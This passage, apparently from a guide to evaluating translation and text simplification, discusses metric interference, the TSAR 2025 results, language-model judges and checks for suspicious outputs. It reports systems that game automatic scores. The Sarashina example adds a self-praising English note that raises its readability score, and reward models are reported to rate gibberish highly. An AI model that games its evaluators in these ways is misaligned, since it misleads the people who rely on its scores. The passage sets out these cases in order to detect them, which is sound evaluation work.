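Switching to a related metric helps a little, but most learned translation metrics are trained on the human ratings that WMT collects. Lavie reports that COMET-22, the 2022 version of COMET, used ratings from 2017 to 2019. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* reports that MetricX-25 used ratings from 2015 to 2023. If the raters in 2018 scored fluent text too highly, both metrics probably score it too highly as well.

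A different kind of evaluation method shares fewer of MetricX's faults. chrF only counts matching characters, so it does not learn from ratings, and a large language model is trained mostly on other text. The most independent evidence comes from people who use the text for its purpose, such as residents who read the flood notice and then say what they will do with their tap water.

A check should be accurate and independent of the metric used in training. A coin toss is independent of MetricX but isn't an accurate way to judge translations, and an accurate metric is of little use as a check if it makes the same mistakes as MetricX. Suppose that MetricX overrates 100 out of 1,000 bad translations, and that the checking metric also overrates 100. Training on MetricX pushes the model towards the 100 that MetricX overrates. If the two metrics' errors are unrelated, the check overrates only about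 ten of those and exposes the other 90. If both metrics overrate the same 100, the check exposes none of them, even though it looked just as accurate on ordinary text.

A metric also stops being held out if the team uses it to choose which model to release. If the team compares ten versions of its model by chrF and releases the one with the highest score, that score is probably a little too high.

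### When one metric selects and another grades

*Adding Chocolate to Mint* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "metric interference" for cases where the same metric, or a related one, both influences a system's outputs and grades them. In the main experiment, a translation model called Tower wrote 20 candidates for each source text. The researchers then used minimum Bayes risk decoding, which scores each candidate using the others as references and picks the one with the highest average. The table shows results for translation from English to Chinese. The first row is Tower's ordinary output, without any selection.

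| Metric used to select | BLEU | chrF | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | MetricX error points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.46 | 43.23 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 1.40 |
| BLEU | 44.34 | 42.99 | 87.17 | 72.79 | 81.08 | 1.43 |
| COMET | 40.21 | 39.75 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 1.30 |
| BLEURT | 39.14 | 38.91 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 1.29 |

Selecting with COMET raised the COMET score by 1.16 points and lowered BLEU by 4.25. A team that selected with COMET and then checked the result with CometKiwi and MetricX would have seen both improve, even though BLEU and chrF got worse. We can't tell from the table which metrics are right, because BLEU and chrF also penalise good translations that use different words from the reference.

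Scores for individual passages show the distortion more clearly. Pombal and colleagues first compared the ordinary outputs of a large and a small version of Tower. COMET and chrF agreed on the direction of the change for more than 70% of passages. When the researchers compared the small model with and without COMET selection, agreement fell to about 63%. Passages whose chrF score did not change still gained almost two COMET points on average. A gain of that size normally means people prefer the higher-scoring system about 95% of the time. Selection with BLEURT distorted COMET scores in the same way, though less strongly, so a team that selects with BLEURT can't rely on COMET for an unbiased evaluation.

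Human ratings from WMT's 2024 evaluation confirmed that COMET overrated outputs selected with COMET. A larger Tower model that used this kind of selection came first in all 11 language pairs according to the automatic metrics, but not according to the human judges.

The effect is weaker when a metric is used only to select training examples. Pombal and colleagues trained a small Gemma model on 80,000 examples chosen from ten million, either at random or with one of three quality-estimation metrics. On each metric, the model trained on the examples selected with that metric scored best. But BLEU also rose with all three, from 21.70 for random examples to between 23.07 and 26.16, so the gains were probably real even if the metrics exaggerated them.

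As a remedy, Pombal and colleagues propose MintAdjust. They train a statistical model on the outputs of a system that did not use COMET, to predict each output's COMET score from four other metrics. They then replace the COMET scores of the system that did use COMET with the model's predictions. This removes the excess when COMET rates a translation far higher than the other metrics would suggest.

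MintAdjust improves only slightly on uncorrected COMET. The test compared how confidently each metric and the human ratings favoured one system over another, with 1 as perfect agreement. Among strong systems, MintAdjust reached 0.6846 and COMET 0.6775. Among all systems, the two were level (0.8278 and 0.8277). One variant of MintAdjust reached 0.8656, but it was the best of 18 tried on the same test data. Replacing COMET with xCOMET or MetricX, the usual advice, made agreement slightly worse in both comparisons. MintAdjust can't remove a fault that all of its metrics share.

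*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* warns that its automatic ranking may favour systems that choose their outputs by quality estimation or minimum Bayes risk decoding, and says that the human ranking will replace it.

### TSAR 2025: a competition without human ratings

Simplification has had a similar competition, but without a human ranking at the end. In *Findings of the TSAR 2025 Shared Task on Readability-Controlled Text Simplification*, Alva-Manchego, Stodden and colleagues (2025) describe how 20 teams rewrote English paragraphs for learners. The paragraphs came from the British Council's teaching materials, and each rewrite had to match level A2 or B1 of the Common European Framework. English teachers had written a reference for each.

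The organisers combined three measures into a final score. Half of the score depended on the difference between the requested level and the level that a neural network estimated for the text. The other half came from MeaningBERT, a metric trained on human ratings of how well meaning is preserved. Its comparison of the text with the teacher's version counted for a third of the final score, and its comparison with the original counted for a sixth. The organisers rescaled the three measures before combining them, because the level errors varied so much that they would otherwise have dominated the score.

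The level error in the table is the square root of the average squared distance, in levels, so 0 is perfect.

| Texts | Level error | Similarity to original | Similarity to teachers' version |
|---|---|---|---|
| EhiMeNLP, best run (1st of 48) | 0.000 | 0.902 | 0.845 |
| UoL-UPF, best run (2nd) | 0.000 | 0.856 | 0.857 |
| SQUREL, third run (23rd) | 1.153 | 0.979 | 0.819 |
| Teachers' own simplifications | about 0.6 | – | – |

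The network placed all 200 texts from each of three runs at the requested level. The teachers did much worse, with an error equivalent to 36 texts in every 100 being one level off. The organisers consider this normal because levels are a matter of judgement. Still, the programs are unlikely to have understood the levels better than experienced teachers did. At least two of the three perfect runs had used the organisers' own network to discard candidates at the wrong level, so their perfect scores show little more than that the filter worked.

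SQUREL's third run shows a weakness in the similarity scores. It replaced individual difficult words and left the rest of the text almost unchanged, which explains the 0.979. It missed the requested level by more than one step on this measure, yet its similarity to the teachers' versions was only 0.026 below the winner's.

The two runs that scored highest for similarity to the teachers' versions came from UoL-UPF, a team from Leeds and Barcelona that had set out to raise this score. *UoL-UPF at TSAR 2025 Shared Task* (Hayakawa, Khallaf and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team did this without seeing the teachers' versions. Four language models wrote 80 candidates for each text. The team kept those at the right level, ranked them by similarity to the original, and removed near-duplicates until at most 20 were left. It then chose the candidate with the highest average MeaningBERT score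 against the others. For the best run, it included up to 80 more candidates that models had simplified sentence by sentence. At level A2, choosing this way gave an average similarity of 0.840, compared with 0.793 for choosing at random.

The organisers had no time or money for human ratings, so nobody knows whether people would have ranked the 48 runs in the same order. The best available evidence is a single text that Hayakawa and colleagues examined closely, about a crime writer who learned as a child to open car doors with a knife. A linguist's notes on the candidates often disagree with the scores:

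| Candidate | Linguist's assessment | Similarity to teacher's version |
|---|---|---|
| Calls the writer's childhood home "a poor area of Glasgow" | Best of all for learners | 0.768 |
| The version that the team submitted | Strong | 0.847 |
| Gives the writer an award "for writing about crimes" | Adds details that are not in the original | 0.874 |
| Puts the writer on "quiet TV programs" | Changes the meaning | 0.723 |

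The candidate with invented details had the highest score of the 20 in the final comparison, and the linguist's favourite had the second lowest. MeaningBERT correctly identified the worst candidate, and the team's method still picked a good text, perhaps because the method selects the most typical candidate rather than the most extreme. One text and one linguist can't show how often the scores are wrong, but the team itself concludes that the metric rewards shared wording too much.

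### Language models as judges

A large language model can grade a text without a reference and can follow instructions about what matters. In WMT's 2025 comparison of evaluation methods, which covered 16 language pairs, such models were best at judging whole translation systems but did worse than chrF, BERTScore and the similar YiSi-1 on single passages. Lavie calls this result surprising and in need of further analysis. The result matters for win rates like those GPT-4o-mini produced for the Japanese translations, because each of those comparisons concerns a single passage. In tests designed to expose weaknesses, current evaluation systems still scored fluent text with irrelevant content too highly.

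Style can also affect a language model's ratings. In *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?*, Kousha and Thelwall (2026) had three versions of ChatGPT rate the quality of 99,277 research articles from their titles and abstracts. For 3,000 articles in the health and life sciences, they compared these ratings with individual scores by a human expert. In clinical medicine, sentence length had a correlation of 0.306 with ChatGPT's ratings and 0.150 with the expert's scores. In public health the correlations were 0.233 and 0.071, and in biology both were close to zero.

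ChatGPT may give extra credit for long sentences, although correlations can't prove it. The expert was Thelwall, so the comparison depends on one person's judgement. For the full set of articles, Kousha and Thelwall used the average official score of each article's department and found a similar pattern. A model with this bias would be a poor choice for grading texts that are meant to be easy to read, but the bias may not carry over to that task, because judging research quality is different.

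Language models used as graders are also open to metric interference. Pombal and colleagues used Prometheus 2, a language model built for grading, to select among Chinese-to-English translations. The average rating it gave rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET fell from 81.58 to 80.78 and chrF from 49.80 to 46.99. The problem extends to reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) report in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* that leading reward models can score gibberish above real answers.

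One response is to use a jury of several models, so that one model's quirks count for less. Several teams at TSAR 2025 tried something similar for text simplification. In one system, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 criticised and revised each other's texts, and a smaller model chose the best text when they could not agree. Systems that prompted a language model and used another as a judge had a slightly better average rank (6.33) than those that used a program to estimate the level (6.70). But these juries helped to write the texts, and the ranks come from the competition's automatic scores, so they are not evidence that a jury agrees with readers about which text is easier.

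Better evidence comes from translation. In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) had professional linguists mark the errors in 600 English-to-Russian translations, then measured how well other judges, both people and programs, found the same errors. The F1 score in the table combines the share of the errors marked by the linguists that a judge found with the share of the judge's marks that were correct.

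| Judge | Errors found | Marks that were correct | F1 | Picked the better of two translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another linguist | 46.8% | 44.3% | 45.5 | 75.3% |
| WMT's own annotators | 12.3% | 61.9% | 20.6 | 42.7% |
| xCOMET-XXL | 18.3% | 36.4% | 24.3 | 58.3% |
| One language model | 51.5% | 46.2% | 48.7 | 67.0% |
| Three language models, combined by a fourth step | 60.3% | 45.8% | 52.1 | 69.3% |

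The jury found more errors than a single model, and almost the same share of its marks were correct. It cost about a twentieth as much as the linguists. Combining different models worked better than running one model several times, as one would expect if models of the same kind make the same mistakes. The linguists were still better at judging which translation was better overall.

Popov and colleagues chose the instructions and examples for their judges partly by testing them on these same translations, which may have inflated the results, although they report that several of their choices also helped in other languages. The translations came from ordinary systems that had not been trained to score well with this jury, so the jury may be less accurate when its scores are used as a reward.

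### Asking people the right question

The most direct test of readability is whether readers understand the text. Hayakawa and colleagues say their simplifications would need ratings or comprehension questions before anyone could call them useful to learners. For the flood notice, a good question is "How long should you boil the water?" The version "Boil your water. The flood made it dirty." scores better on sentence length than the full notice, but it doesn't answer the question. A Japanese child who received a reply in English would fail any comprehension question about it.

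Comprehension questions have to come from the original text, and someone should write them before seeing the outputs. Otherwise they may cover only what the simplified version happens to keep. Some people already know the answers. If 60% of a comparison group can answer a question about a notice without reading it, and 75% of readers get it right, the notice has helped far less than the 75% suggests. The readers must resemble the intended audience, so adult native speakers recruited online are a poor substitute for children or language learners. A false statement that the model has added also goes unnoticed unless a question happens to touch on it.

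Comprehension tests also need many readers. If 70% of readers answer correctly after reading one version and 80% after reading another, a team needs about 290 independent answers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Asking each person ten questions reduces the number of readers needed, but by less than a factor of ten, because a strong reader tends to get all of them right.

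The usual check for translation is to have people mark errors. Lavie gives the example of an Italian sentence meaning "We don't speak Italian" that a system translates as "I don't speak Spanish!" The translation is fluent and easy to read, but an annotator who knows Italian would mark both "I" and "Spanish" as errors. Under MQM, a common protocol, the annotator gives each error a type and a severity, and the severities determine the score. Under the newer ESA protocol, annotators skip the types and, after marking the errors, give an overall score from 0 to 100.

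The results depend heavily on who marks the errors. In Popov and colleagues' study, even two professional linguists agreed on fewer than half of them. WMT's annotators, following the ESA protocol, found only 26.6% of the serious errors, compared with 65.3% for another linguist. To limit the cost, WMT had people rate only the half of its 2025 test texts on which the systems' translations differed most. This is a sensible way to compare systems, but it could miss a fault they all share.

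Error marking can work for simplification as well. Wu and Arase (2024), in *An In-depth Evaluation of GPT-4 in Sentence Simplification*, argue that a single rating for simplicity is hard to interpret, because a sentence can become easier in one place and harder in another. Annotators had shown low agreement when using an earlier scheme with 21 types of edit, so Wu and Arase reduced it to seven types of error: words or structures that become harder, words or structures that change the meaning, unclear references, repetition, and invented content. They found that GPT-4 made fewer errors than an older specialised model but had trouble replacing difficult words. The automatic metrics could detect large differences in quality, but not the smaller ones among GPT-4's mostly good outputs. An error count does not show whether a learner would understand the simplified sentence.

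### Checking one suspicious output

When Sarashina translated a headline, it added a long English note after the Japanese sentence, praising the sentence as suitable for children. The output's readability and BLEURT scores add up to 1.38, compared with 1.34 for a plain Japanese translation, so someone who sees only the totals would keep the output with the note.

A language check is the easiest place to start. Detectors can miss text that mixes languages, so the team should run one on each sentence separately. That should find the English note. The same check would catch a Korean answer to a request for Chinese, but not the German hotel review that BLEURT overrated, because that review was in the requested language.

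The next check is length. A headline should not become a paragraph, so this output would stand out against the usual ratio of Japanese characters to English words. Checking length also exposes repeated translations and notices cut down to "Flood. Water. Boil." It does not catch a mistranslation of normal length.

To detect copying, an output should be compared with both its source and the model's answers to different requests. The comparison with the source is needed because quality-estimation metrics can give a perfect score to an output that just repeats it, as Liu and colleagues point out. Comparing answers to different requests would have revealed the hotel review within minutes. Sarashina's note would probably pass both checks, since the model wrote it for this headline.

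Viewed separately, the two scores show an unusual combination of high readability and low BLEURT. The team can then delete the note and score the Japanese sentence alone. If readability falls and BLEURT rises, the note was raising the readability score although it helps no Japanese child. This test works for any suspicious passage and takes almost no effort, but it fails if the same fault raises both scores.

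A held-out judge should differ in kind from BLEURT. chrF would be a reasonable choice, because an English note shares almost no characters with a Japanese reference. A language model could also spot the note, but if asked whether the text suits children, it might accept the note's claim that it does. Asking whether every part of the output translates something in the headline is safer, and would also expose invented claims in fluent Japanese, which the checks on language and length would miss.

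Finally, a person should read the output. A bilingual reader would mark the note as an addition and check the Japanese sentence for errors that the earlier steps can't find, such as the translation in which people worked from "homework". A Japanese reader who knows no English could say whether the sentence makes sense and what the pictures in the headline show.

The team still has to find out how common the problem is. It can search all outputs for English sentences, but that finds only faults it already knows about, so it should also read some outputs chosen at random. If it reads 60 and finds no serious fault in any of them, the true share of outputs with a serious fault is probably below 5%, which could still mean up to 500 bad texts in every 10,000.
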